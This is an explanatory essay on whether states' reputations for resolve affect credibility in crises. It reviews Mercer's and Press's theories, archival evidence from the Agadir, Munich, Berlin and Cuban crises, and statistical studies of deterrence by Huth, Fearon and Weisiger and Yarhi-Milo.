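In the Agadir Crisis, Germany faced a British adversary that stood firm. In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir to demand compensation for French gains, and the British chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, warned publicly that Britain would not accept peace if it meant humiliation. Germany settled for part of the French Congo. That November the Conservative leader Ernst von Heydebrand inferred lasting British hostility from this one speech, telling the German parliament that it had shown Germans, like a flash in the night, where the enemy was.

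The evidence about loyal allies is mixed. Britain supported France in both Moroccan crises, yet in early August 1914 the French ambassador in London despaired over whether Britain would fight. Mercer could argue that France had given Britain no credit for its earlier support. But Britain had always refused to sign an alliance, and its cabinet was divided, so an unbiased ambassador would have worried too. Wilhelm II, by contrast, seemed to credit his ally's loyalty. After Algeciras, he telegraphed the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister to praise him as a brilliant second on the dueling ground and promise him the same service in return. But a monarch's message of thanks is poor evidence of what he privately believed.

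### What the documents leave out

A few quotations cannot decide the matter, because each of these crises produced thousands of dispatches, in which diplomats probably expressed every possible view. Mercer's systematic reading is stronger evidence, but Dafoe and colleagues point out that officials rarely write down what their colleagues already believe. If the whole German foreign office thought Britain was resolute, nobody would have had a reason to argue the point in a memorandum, and a historian would find little trace of that reputation even if it had influenced every decision.

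They also note that crises are not a random sample. A leader who expects backing down to do serious harm will try not to, so the retreats historians can study are disproportionately ones that leaders expected to do little harm. They also question what counts as a reputational inference. In their view, an official who calls a foreign leader "weak" or "unreliable" because of something that leader did has already made one.

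Situational explanations are also difficult to interpret. Russia's army was in bad shape in 1909, and Germany was isolated at Algeciras. A retreat under such pressure reveals little about a state's disposition, even to an unbiased observer. An Austrian who attributed Russia's retreat to the condition of its army fits Mercer's theory, but he may also have been right. Evidence of bias would have to show that observers who disliked the retreat explained it differently, as in the comparison of Russia's two audiences, or that an observer cited the situation when there was little pressure.

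### Dulles and Soviet concessions

The clearest early description of a statesman who explained away an adversary's welcome acts comes from the Cold War and concerns aims rather than resolve. *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) starts from the premise that decision makers act on their image of a situation rather than on the situation itself. Their image of another state depends on their wider beliefs and may be false. Holsti studied John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959.

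Holsti collected more than four hundred public documents in which Dulles discussed the Soviet Union. He coded how hostile Dulles said Soviet policy was, how strong and successful he said the country was, and whether he described it as good or bad in general. When Dulles saw Soviet policy becoming less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, but his general opinion of it barely changed. He took friendlier behavior as a sign that the Soviets were in trouble and trusted them no more than before.

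In 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops from Austria, and Dulles attributed the decision to the failure of Soviet policy in Europe. When it announced a large cut in its armed forces in 1956, he pointed to its economic difficulties and added that he would rather have the soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs. On this view, Soviet hostility confirmed that Moscow was hostile, while concessions showed only that Western pressure was working, so nothing the Soviet government did could count in its favor. Political scientists later called this pattern the inherent bad faith model.

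*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* finds a related pattern in his statements on the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death, on Soviet disarmament efforts, and on brinkmanship (risking war to win a dispute). An argument is self-sealing if its defender can reinterpret any apparent counterevidence as support. The article connects this to a habit of crediting good outcomes to one's own efforts and blaming bad ones on things beyond one's control. If Dulles believed his own pressure had produced a concession, he had a reason to respond with more pressure, and a Soviet leader who had hoped for something in return would have learned not to try again.

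Holsti's evidence has limits. Dulles was speaking in public, to allies he did not want to relax and to a Congress that voted on the defense budget, and he may have thought better of some Soviet concessions than he let on. He may also have been right to discount several of them. The Soviet economy had trouble supporting such a large army, and a few months after the troop cut was announced, Soviet forces put down the revolution in Hungary. But the stability of his opinion of the Soviets counts against him, because even concessions made under pressure are weak evidence of goodwill and should have improved that opinion slightly.

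### Are allies outsiders?

In 1997 the journal *Security Studies* published critical assessments of Mercer's book by Dale Copeland and Paul Huth. According to Maeda in the NIDS survey, Copeland questions Mercer's assumption that a state sees its ally as "other" rather than "self". Two states in a long alliance may instead see themselves as one team facing a common enemy. People tend to explain their own good behavior by their character and their own bad behavior by circumstances, and do the reverse for others. A protected state that saw its ally as part of its own team would therefore take the ally's support as proof of good character and excuse the occasional failure, so the ally could earn a reputation for resolve.

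The objection matters because loyal allies are one of only two cases on which Mercer and deterrence theory disagree. It is also hard to dismiss using evidence from before 1914, when alliances varied widely. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879. Britain and Russia had settled their quarrels in Asia only in 1907, and many British officials still regarded Russia as a rival. If Copeland is right, Vienna should have given Berlin credit for its support in 1909, and London should have been quick to think badly of St. Petersburg.

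Huth asked whom observers draw conclusions about. When Delcassé fell, Balfour might have learned something about France, the French cabinet or one frightened prime minister, and only a lesson about France would still have mattered after the next change of government. Huth's conclusion about the evidence lay between the two camps. He found "weak support for the strong-interdependence-of-commitments argument", the idea that a state's conduct anywhere affects its credibility everywhere.

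Harvey and Mitton use Huth's finding against Mercer. They argue that Mercer refuted a theory no serious student of deterrence holds, since nobody thinks the last crisis alone determines what others expect. They also doubt that quarrels among European great powers around 1910 can show how a small state today will judge an American threat. Their first objection holds for theorists but less well for politicians. Mercer was also arguing with Truman and his advisers, who did talk as if one retreat would invite aggression everywhere.

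Mercer replied to his critics in the same issue, and he has not given up the claim. Dafoe and colleagues quote him as writing in 2013 that "decision makers wrongly believe" they obtain reputations. Taken literally, this goes further than his book, which accepted that adversaries could gain reputations for resolve and allies could gain reputations for lacking it.

Gregory Miller's *Shadow of the Past* (2012) is the longest answer to Mercer on allies. It covers the same three crises as Mercer's book and adds the British search for an ally between 1901 and 1905. Miller examines reliability, meaning a record of keeping promises to allies, and concludes that reliable states found reliable allies more easily and had more freedom within their alliances. If governments explained all loyal behavior by circumstances, as Mercer says, a record of loyalty should not have brought these rewards.

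Italy's case does not favor Miller over Mercer. Italy made a secret agreement with France in 1902 while still allied to Germany, and gave Germany little help at Algeciras. German and Austrian leaders came to expect little of it, but Mercer also predicts that an ally that behaves badly will gain a bad reputation. The useful comparisons are between allies that kept their promises and allies that had not yet had to, but strength and prosperity could also explain differences between these groups. Strong and prosperous states make attractive partners whatever their record, and they are also better able to keep their promises. Miller and Mercer may both be partly right, because a government can trust an ally to honor a treaty while doubting that it would risk a war the treaty does not cover.

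### Adversaries who look weak whatever they do

Shannon and Dennis (2007) challenge the other half of Mercer's theory in *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation*, a study of how militant Islamists perceived American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world since the 1980s. Shannon and Dennis argue that enemies can get a reputation for irresolution even when observers welcome their retreat, and that biased observers may deny them a reputation for resolve even when they stand firm.

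Osama bin Laden's statements illustrate the first point. In his 1996 declaration of war on the United States, he cited two American withdrawals as proof of weakness: from Beirut, after a bombing killed 241 servicemen in 1983, and from Somalia, after 18 soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993. He welcomed both retreats, yet he attributed both to American character. By Mercer's account, he should have concluded that Lebanon and Somalia were not worth much to Washington, which was arguably true. The United States had also sent half a million troops to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but this did not persuade him that Americans were resolute.

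The observer's wishes play a large role in both theories. In Mercer's, the observer likes or dislikes what the rival did, whereas in Shannon and Dennis's, the observer wants the rival to be a certain kind of actor and explains each act in a way that protects the belief that it is. A movement that needs recruits for a war against a superpower, for example, has a strong motive to believe that superpowers are cowards. The two kinds of wish lead to opposite predictions about retreats, and both may well exist within one foreign ministry.

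Shannon and Dennis agree with Mercer's policy advice and strengthen it, because they argue that firmness does not impress militant Islamists at all. But they reject his reassuring claim that a retreat does not harm a state's reputation with its adversaries. It is uncertain how far their account applies to other adversaries. A movement with no territory or army to lose can survive misjudging its enemy for longer than a government can, and propaganda exaggerates contempt for the enemy.

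### What counts as welcome

Mercer's predictions depend on whether the observer welcomed an act, and the labels "ally" and "adversary" are not always a good guide to that. The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"* quotes Mercer as writing that the French worried about the American response in Korea in 1950 because they feared American resolve would bring on a major war over a place of little strategic importance, not because they doubted American credibility. According to the table of four cases, the French should have explained their ally's firmness by the situation. But they did not welcome that firmness, so the principle behind the table implies that they should have explained it by American character and concluded that the United States was resolute, perhaps dangerously so.

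The principle is the better guide, but it can make the theory hard to refute, because it lets the researcher decide afterwards whether an official welcomed a rival's act. If a minister explained a rival's concession by its circumstances, a historian can say that he welcomed it, as the theory requires. If the minister had instead called it a trick, typical of a deceitful enemy, the historian could say that he had not welcomed it. Dulles's remark about Soviet soldiers and atomic bombs shows how easily this could happen, because he regarded even a cut in the Soviet army as bad news. If researchers may also decide afterwards whether an ally belonged to the observer's own team, they can fit the theory to almost any explanation an official might give.

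The theory can be tested without circular reasoning. A researcher can use documents written before an act to work out what observers wanted, then have someone who has not seen those documents classify the explanations written afterward. For Russia's retreat in 1909, the French note of February would serve as evidence that France did not want Russia to fight. The theory would then predict that the French blamed the retreat on circumstances, even though Russia was their ally. This prediction could be false, and it differs from the one in the table, so a researcher has to choose between the two before reading the files for April.

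## Press's argument and the archives of three sets of crises

Mercer's cases end before the First World War. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press tested past actions theory against his own current calculus theory in three later sets of crises, in which leaders had to decide whether to believe a threat.

### The two theories and the evidence for each

Press calls it the conventional wisdom that credibility depends on a record of keeping commitments. On that view, every bluff makes a state's next threat less believable. If credibility depends instead on present power and interests, a state that has bluffed for years can still be entirely believable where it has a strong army and enough at stake. Its threats can also be believable in one country but not in another on the same day.

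Press tracked how seriously leaders took a rival's threats over time, to see whether credibility rose and fell with the rival's record or with its strength. He also looked at the reasons leaders gave for their judgments. If a minister expected the enemy to back down because it had done so the year before, that was evidence for past actions theory, while a prediction based on the number of enemy divisions was evidence for current calculus theory. As HuffPost notes, Press relied on official transcripts and declassified memos rather than public statements, which leaders make to persuade.

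| Who judged whom | The rival's record | Credibility under past actions theory | Credibility under current calculus theory | What Press found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany judged Britain and France, 1938–39 | Repeated concessions | Low in 1938, lower in 1939 | High while the Allies looked stronger, then low | High, then low |
| The United States and Britain judged the Soviet Union over Berlin, 1958–61 | Deadlines set and then dropped | Falling | Rising with Soviet power | Rising |
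| The United States judged the Soviet Union over Cuba, 1962 | The same dropped deadlines | Low | High where Soviet forces were strong, as around Berlin | High |

### Britain and France in German eyes

In September 1938 Hitler was threatening to attack Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking border region. Britain and France had only protested when Germany brought back conscription in 1935, sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. A German who judged them by this record would have expected them to abandon Czechoslovakia too.

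Some senior German officers expected Britain and France to fight. General Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's general staff, argued in memoranda that summer that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring both countries into a war that Germany would lose. He resigned in August. Hitler was more confident, but he too reasoned from circumstances. In November 1937 he had told his commanders that Britain had probably written off the Czechs because of the difficulties of its empire and its fear of another long war. At the Munich conference in late September, Britain and France let him have the Sudetenland.

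Press finds that the Allies lost credibility between 1938 and 1939, but this alone does not support his theory. Munich had also worsened the Allies' record, so a theory based on past conduct predicts the same loss. The evidence that distinguishes the two theories is the fear some Germans felt in 1938, when the Allies' record was already bad, and the reasons Germans gave in 1939.

The most famous of those reasons seems to contradict Press. On August 22, 1939, ten days before the invasion of Poland, Hitler told his senior commanders that Britain and France would probably stay out. *Address to the commanding generals, on the decision to attack Poland* (Hitler, 1939) records him as saying: "Our enemies are little worms. I saw them in Munich." A second official translation, *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief* (Hitler, 1939), has "small fry" instead of "worms". People have quoted the remark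 ever since as proof that backing down invites aggression.

Press thinks others have made too much of Hitler's remark about Munich, and the rest of the speech mostly supports him. The remark takes up two sentences in a passage about how Germany's enemies had wrongly counted on Russia to oppose it. Hitler spent far longer on Allied weakness. He said Britain could send at most three divisions to the continent, had only 150 anti-aircraft guns, and would not have a much stronger navy before 1941 or 1942. He said France was short of men and its artillery was out of date. He expected a blockade to fail because Germany could get grain, coal and metals from the east, and he thought an attack from the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications, was impossible. He also argued from the Allies' interests, saying they would risk a great deal in a war and could gain only a little.

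But Hitler also drew on the past. He judged the Allied leaders' disposition, calling them "below average" and saying there were no men of action among them. He reminded the commanders that he had received a warning through France a week before he sent troops into the Rhineland, and that the risk had paid off. He also said at the start that he wanted to strengthen their confidence, so even this secret speech was an attempt to persuade. The generals had worried about Allied armies the year before, so he needed to discuss those armies whether or not they had shaped his own decision.

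In another version of the speech, which the American journalist Louis Lochner obtained and Fordham University reproduces, Hitler openly drew the inference from Munich. He called the British and French prime ministers "poor worms" whom he had met at Munich, and predicted that they would be "too cowardly to attack". According to Consider the Source New York's *Translation of Hitler's Obersalzberg Speech* (1947), prosecutors submitted this text to the Nuremberg tribunal, which judged it unreliable and did not use it. Historians still disagree about the more extreme records of the speech. Notes from Poland reports that the German historian Norman Domeier argued in 2022 that records in which Hitler called for the destruction of Polish men, women and children are genuine. If Lochner's text is accurate, the speech fits past actions theory better than Press allows, though even in this version Hitler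 immediately added that Germany could withstand a blockade.

Testing current calculus theory also requires a measure of how strong a rival seemed to those judging it, and in the 1930s people on both sides could think their own side was the weaker one. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders believed the balance had already shifted in Germany's favor by 1936 and were giving ground to gain time to rearm. Yet in 1938 Beck thought the Allies would win. A historian therefore has to establish what German officers thought of Allied strength from documents other than those in which they judged Allied threats, because otherwise any general who feared those threats would be counted as having thought the Allies were strong.

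If Ripsman and Levy are right, the Munich concessions also revealed little about Britain's disposition, because even a resolute government might have wanted more time. Hitler partly understood this, and told his commanders that Britain did not want a war for another two or three years, which he gave as a reason to attack now. He also expected that the Allies would probably stay out, but Britain and France declared war on September 3, though they did very little to help Poland.

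### Soviet deadlines over Berlin

The Berlin crises test the theories better, because the Soviet record of carrying out threats got worse while Soviet power grew. West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, and its small American, British and French garrisons depended on access routes that Soviet forces could close. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave and threatened to hand control of the routes to East Germany if they did not. He let the deadline pass in May 1959 without doing so. In June 1961 he set another deadline, for the end of that year, but dropped it in October.

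An observer judging by this record would have taken each new threat less seriously. In *What causes credibility?*, the doctoral thesis that preceded his book, Press found in American and British archives that Soviet credibility instead grew between 1958 and 1962. Officials assessed it by asking what Khrushchev could do and whether doing it would serve his interests, not by looking at past Soviet behavior.

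There were good reasons to think Khrushchev's position was improving. In 1957 the Soviet Union had tested long-range rockets and launched Sputnik. Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* describes how he took to brandishing his missiles whenever he faced a stubborn problem, such as Berlin. He also had a growing interest in Germany. *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959* (George and Smoke, 1974) notes that NATO had adopted a plan in December 1957 to station nuclear missiles in Europe under American control, and that some would soon be on German soil for the first time.

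Western policy changed in the direction Press describes. President Dwight Eisenhower refused to enlarge the army in 1959, while Kennedy called up reserves in the summer of 1961 and urged Americans to prepare fallout shelters. That June, British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan worried in his diary about drifting into nuclear war over Berlin. But Kennedy already wanted stronger conventional forces when he took office, so his buildup does not prove that he found Khrushchev more believable than Eisenhower had.

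It is also unclear how badly the missed deadlines should have hurt Khrushchev's credibility. The first brought the Western powers to a conference in Geneva and was followed by his tour of the United States, so he got something for withdrawing it. In August 1961 he backed the building of the Berlin Wall, which showed that he would act when he could avoid a direct clash. Closing the access routes could have started a nuclear war.

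Under the *s* + *d* model, an unbiased observer should have inferred little from such restraint. If the types are resolute and irresolute instead of aggressive and restrained, and there is strong pressure against carrying out the threat (*s* = −3), one failure to carry it out lowers the probability that the rival is resolute only from 0.50 to 0.47. Two failures lower it to 0.45, and four to 0.39. An American official who used the record carefully would therefore have lowered his estimate of Khrushchev's resolve only slightly. This weakens the Berlin case as a test, because past actions theory predicts a large loss of credibility only if observers ignore the danger of carrying out the threat. Unlike Press's theory, however, the model doesn't explain why Soviet credibility rose.

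### Cuba and the fear for Berlin

Khrushchev had let two Berlin deadlines go by, so past actions theory predicts that Kennedy's advisers would have dismissed Soviet threats by October 1962. In September, the Soviet government had warned that an American attack on Cuba would mean war. Press finds that senior American officials took the danger very seriously and were convinced that Khrushchev would answer a forceful move against Cuba with an attack on Berlin.

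According to The New York Review of Books, Kennedy's crisis advisers worried that an air strike would bring a Soviet response somewhere the balance of forces favored Moscow, notably in Berlin. Their fear matched the local balance, as Press's theory predicts, since the United States was much stronger in the Caribbean but the Soviet Union was much stronger around Berlin.

The nuclear balance fits the theory less well. In September 1961 American intelligence sharply cut its estimate of the Soviet long-range missile force, so officials in 1962 knew the United States was in a much stronger position than they had feared a year or two earlier. If credibility depends on relative strength, Soviet threats should have become less believable. But if officials cared mainly about how many American cities a few surviving missiles could destroy, the threats could have remained just as believable. Press needs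 to specify beforehand which kind of power counts.

Kennedy did reason from the Soviets' past conduct at least once. On October 19 he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviets a clear line to take Berlin, as they had been able to act in Hungary while Britain and France were fighting in Egypt in 1956. He was recalling how Soviet leaders had used an opportunity, not whether they had carried out their threats. Press's past actions theory covers only a record of keeping or breaking commitments, so a leader can reason from a rival's past without supporting the theory.

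General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, disagreed with Kennedy. He thought the Soviets would leave Berlin alone if the United States attacked, and would push hard there if it did nothing, because they would think the Americans were retreating. He compared the planned blockade to the appeasement at Munich. LeMay expected Soviet leaders to draw a lesson from American restraint, but he did not mention that Khrushchev had dropped his deadlines, which would have helped his case.

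### Leaders who expect their own record to count

Press found this inconsistency throughout the American and British documents. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* quotes him as saying that leaders who do not judge an enemy's credibility by its past actions still assume that the enemy will judge theirs that way. They take care to keep their own commitments but pay little attention to whether their adversaries keep theirs.

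Dafoe and colleagues distinguish a first-order belief, about what another actor is like, from a second-order belief, about what others believe. Two observers can both think a state is weak while each believes the other thinks it is strong. Kennedy based his first-order belief about Khrushchev on the Soviet forces around Berlin, but his second-order belief was that Khrushchev would judge him by his past behavior.

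The American Conservative offers two explanations for why leaders worry about reputation. They may assume that their opponents are more aggressive than they are and will probably exploit any sign of weakness. Or they may fear that hard-liners at home will accuse them of squandering the country's credibility. Fear of domestic critics would explain concern expressed in speeches better than concern expressed in secret memos. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) cite a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. Twenty years later, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that damage to his country's reputation was one of the main objections to leaving Afghanistan. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suggest a simpler explanation, that leaders worry about reputation because it matters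 and Press has looked for it in the wrong place.

In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), the political scientist Ted Hopf had already examined the lessons Soviet leaders drew from American victories and defeats in the Third World, including Vietnam. If Truman and Schelling were right, the defeats should have made Soviet leaders doubt that the United States would defend its main allies. Hopf found that they did not use American conduct in the Third World to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

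Hopf's finding supports Press with evidence from the Soviet side of the Cold War, and it suggests that the Vietnam memo was wrong about at least part of its audience. But it concerns only what Soviet officials inferred about major places from American conduct in minor ones. After Vietnam, a Soviet official could have expected the Americans to defend West Germany as firmly as ever but to stay out of the next civil war in Africa.

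### Where estimates of interest come from

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mainly object that Press treats reputation and interests as competing explanations, when observers often learn about a state's interests from its past actions. If a government gives up a territory rather than fight, others conclude that it did not value the territory much or that it sees war as very damaging. Later, an official may say only that "they don't care enough to fight". Press would count this as evidence for current calculus theory, even if the official formed the belief by watching the earlier retreat. In most formal models of reputation, the past affects behavior in this way, by changing beliefs about what the other side wants and what losses it will accept.

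One passage in Hitler's speech shows how hard it is to sort a leader's reasons into past and present. He told his commanders that Poland had asked Britain for a loan to buy arms, but Britain had offered only credit for British goods that it could not even deliver. He added that the British were not risking eight million pounds in Poland, although they had put half a billion into China, and concluded that Britain did not really want to support Poland. This was a judgment of British interests based on British conduct. The conduct was recent and had nothing to do with a broken threat, so it does not prove that a reputation for irresolution influenced him.

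Press concedes that if a leader used a rival's history of keeping commitments to assess its interests or power, this would be evidence that reputation matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that in practice he pays much more attention to whether leaders mention past crises when making predictions than to how they estimated a rival's interests. Harvey and Mitton make much the same complaint. In their version of deterrence theory, a threat needs clear communication, a commitment, the ability to carry it out and evidence of resolve. That evidence can come from the present crisis or from similar past ones.

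Studies of crises may also miss much of the effect of a rival's past conduct. The political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders in a crisis concentrate on new information, such as troop movements and diplomats' statements, because they had already taken the rival's past into account before the crisis began. That record may therefore have its largest effect on *general deterrence*, the discouraging of challenges before a crisis begins.

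Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo use the Falklands War to illustrate both points. Before Argentina invaded the islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain would negotiate. He based this on a series of British retreats going back to the Suez Crisis of 1956, especially the one from Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), where he thought Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its own subjects. During the crisis, Argentine officials repeatedly said that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them. A historian who read only the documents written between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would find discussion of British interests but no mention of Suez or Rhodesia.

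An invented example shows how a defender's record can lead to a crisis and then go unmentioned when officials discuss it. Suppose a challenger will gain 10 if the defender gives in and lose 20 if the defender fights, so a challenge is worthwhile only if the chance of a fight is below one in three. Without any record, the challenger would put that chance at 0.50 and leave the defender alone. A history of concessions lowers the estimate to 0.25, so the challenger makes the challenge. The defender then sends a fleet. A state that means to fight is nine times as likely to do this as one that does not, so the challenger's estimate rises to 0.75. It would have risen to 0.90 without the earlier concessions, so the record still has some influence, even though the challenger's cabinet will be talking about the fleet.

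Press could answer that the Argentines also had current reasons for confidence. The islands were about 8,000 miles from Britain, and in 1981 the British government had announced it would withdraw *Endurance*, its only naval ship regularly stationed in the area. Costa Méndez also used history selectively, because in 1956 Britain had invaded Egypt and stopped only under heavy American pressure. Perhaps he already believed that Britain would not fight and picked the precedents to match. Still, in the Falklands case a foreign minister cited a rival's past before a crisis, which is when Fearon's argument implies researchers should look for the influence of past conduct.

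American intelligence officers did the same before the Cuban Missile Crisis. In an estimate of September 19, 1962, they judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because doing so would break with Soviet practice and be much riskier than anything Moscow had yet been willing to do. The missiles were already on their way when the estimate was issued. Press's chapter on Cuba covers how Americans judged Soviet threats after they had found the missiles, when what the Soviet Union usually did was a less urgent question.

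### How far the archives can answer

Press's findings about the reasons leaders gave cannot answer this objection, because an official can use the past without mentioning it. His finding that Soviet credibility grew is more useful, because Khrushchev's dropped deadlines should have made his threats less credible however Western officials used the record. If they had treated it as evidence of Soviet interests, for example, they should have concluded that he cared less about Berlin than he claimed.

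But growing Soviet power could have hidden a small loss of reputation. In the *s* + *d* example, two dropped deadlines reduced the odds that the rival was resolute by about a fifth. If new missiles had meanwhile doubled the odds that it would carry out a threat, an observer would have seen credibility rise by about 60 percent and might have thought the deadlines had done no harm. To measure the harm, one would have to compare Khrushchev with an otherwise identical leader who had the same missiles but no history of bluffing.

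Later crises raise the same difficulty. In May 2013, as people urged President Barack Obama to enforce his warning to Syria about chemical weapons, Press and Jennifer Lind doubted that other adversaries would learn much from American restraint. Dartmouth's *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013) quotes them as saying it "strains credulity" that North Korean leader Kim Jong Un would see such restraint as permission to conquer a major American ally. That August, Syrian forces killed about 1,400 people with sarin, and Obama threatened air strikes. Syrian President Bashar al-Assad then agreed to give up his chemical weapons.

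Harvey and Mitton believe the American record in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq helped make the threat credible. By their own count, though, the United States had failed to respond to eleven earlier chemical attacks in Syria. If Assad had judged the threat by those failures, he would have had reason to ignore it. He could also see American warships in the eastern Mediterranean and a Senate committee voting to authorize force, the sort of evidence Press would expect him to use. Without records of what Assad told his advisers, the case fits either account.

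Some leaders do cite the past when judging whether an enemy will fight. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, as saying that the United States had left Lebanon "immediately when some marines were killed". They argue that later American caution about casualties, in Somalia and Kosovo, strengthened his belief that Americans would not accept the losses needed to overthrow him. Press's cases all involve great powers that had large staffs to count the enemy's forces and were judging other great powers. A ruler with poor intelligence and frightened advisers may rely more on a few memorable events.

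Press limits his main claim. In the passage that Dartmouth reproduces from his book, he writes that power and interests drive a country's credibility "at least during crises". Yet he concludes that countries which fought wars to build a reputation for resolve wasted money and lives. That conclusion also needs evidence about general deterrence, because if a war persuades rivals not to start later crises, its benefits will not appear in the minutes of any crisis meeting. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo find statistically that states which back down face more challenges afterwards.

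### Whether the record would have helped

Press shows that leaders in severe crises seldom cite a rival's past, but he does not show that the past would have misled them. In October 1962, Khrushchev's history of dropping his threats would have suggested that he would retreat again, and he did. Americans might have been less afraid if they had paid more attention to that history, but they never attacked Cuba, so they never found out whether he would have responded by moving against Berlin.

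In other cases the record was misleading. Past Soviet caution suggested that Moscow would not put missiles in Cuba, Munich suggested that Britain would abandon Poland, and the end of the British Empire suggested that Britain would let the Falklands go. But famous crises are a poor sample for judging how well past conduct predicts future conduct, because many of them began when somebody misjudged an opponent. When a government correctly infers from a rival's record that it will fight, and leaves it alone, no crisis occurs.

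## Statistics: whether states that back down are challenged more often

If a record of firmness prevents crises, the evidence will be in the years when nobody challenged a state with that record. Statisticians can include those years by comparing how often states with different records face new challenges. The early studies looked only at crises that had already begun, which can make a useful reputation appear to have no effect.

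### Huth's 58 crises

Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, examined 58 crises in which one state, the challenger, threatened another, and a third state, the defender, threatened to fight on the victim's side. Political scientists call this extended immediate deterrence, "extended" because the defender is protecting another state and "immediate" because the crisis has already started. The defender succeeds if the challenger does not carry out its threat. Among other things, Huth looked at how each defender had behaved in its last confrontation with the same challenger.

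Defenders that had backed down under pressure were more likely to fail the next time, as Schelling would expect. But defenders that had bullied the challenger into retreating were also more likely to fail. Huth argued that backing down damages a defender's credibility, while bullying makes the challenger determined not to retreat again. How the defender had treated other countries made no difference.

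Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, found a flaw in Huth's comparison. Huth had recorded whether the defender bullied, gave in or bargained its way to a stalemate in the earlier crisis. Cases with no earlier crisis scored zero on all three, so the statistics compared each kind of conduct with having no history. When Fearon compared the three kinds with one another, he found no reliable difference in their effects. Differences as large as those in the data would turn up about one time in three even if all three had the same effect.

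Defenders' threats failed more often when the two states had clashed before. They failed in roughly half of the 40 crises with an earlier clash, compared with 2 of the 18 without one. (Fearon gives 18 failures in those 40, but the 24 failures in the whole dataset imply 22.) The data could not show that the defender's behavior in the earlier clash made a difference.

### How firmness can look like failure

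Fearon's explanation, set out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), is that challengers choose their crises. As an invented example, suppose a hundred governments want something from a defender. Ninety are opportunists, who will demand it only if they expect the defender to give in, and will drop the demand if it mobilizes. The other ten want it badly enough to go ahead regardless.

A defender with a firm record faces only the ten determined challengers, and its threats fail every time. A defender with a weak record faces all one hundred, and ninety give up if it surprises them by mobilizing. Anyone who studied only the crises would conclude that a weak record leads to a 90 percent success rate and a firm record to a rate of zero, and would miss the ninety crises that the firm record prevented.

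Fearon finds the same logic in two German decisions. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, and German diplomats thought the United States very unlikely to object. President Theodore Roosevelt then assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, even though it had no strong reason to think he would go to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant that Russia was about as likely to fight for Serbia as to back off, and he supported Austria-Hungary anyway. Russia's mobilization was a more believable threat than Roosevelt's fleet and convinced the Germans that Russia would fight, but it did not stop them because they had already accepted that risk.

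The argument also explains an odd pattern in Huth's crises after 1945. Defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15 cases and defenders without them in 2 of 9, although nuclear threats played a part in at most two of those crises. Fearon thinks states seldom challenged a nuclear power over anything it obviously cared about, so the crises that did occur were mostly probes in distant places.

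His evidence on alliances is thinner, because he had only 24 cases in which to see whether the defender fought. Defenders were slightly more likely to fight for a formal ally, yet their threats on behalf of allies were less likely to work, as he predicted. Contrary to his argument, defenders that traded heavily with the threatened state were more likely both to fight and to succeed.

Researchers disagreed about which cases belonged in the data. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of the cases that Huth and Bruce Russett had collected as real deterrence encounters, with two successes at most. Fearon points out that Lebow and Stein had kept the crises in which both sides meant their threats, which is where his theory predicts threats will usually fail. Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalyzed this kind of data with a statistical model that allows for each side anticipating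 the other. They found that many factors do not steadily raise or lower the chance of success, although the standard methods assume they do.

### Counting challenges

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo avoided much of this trouble by asking whether a challenge occurred at all. They used a dataset of 2,332 militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001, which range from threats and border violations to wars. For every year, they entered each pair of states twice, once with each state as the possible challenger, and recorded whether that state started a dispute with the other. They needed to know who started each dispute because a state that has backed down may pick a fight to restore its reputation. Otherwise, they could have counted that fight as a challenge to the state that backed down.

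A state got a bad record if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good record if it used force and won. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out results that observers could read either way. Egypt, for example, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 on the battlefield but showed a good deal of resolve by attacking a stronger Israel.

Each record's score is 1 in the year after the event and falls by 0.1 a year, so a retreat in 1950 counts fully in 1951, half as much in 1956 and not at all from 1961.

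The study controls for other things that make disputes more or less likely: the balance of power between the two states and their combined strength, whether they were allies, neighbors or democracies, and whether either was a major power. It also controls for how many disputes the target had been in over the previous ten years. This last control is essential because a state that is constantly in disputes has more chances both to yield and to be challenged.

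### What happened to states that yielded

A state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge from a given country as one that had not yielded for ten years, even with a control for past activity. Without the control, it was more than two and a half times as likely.

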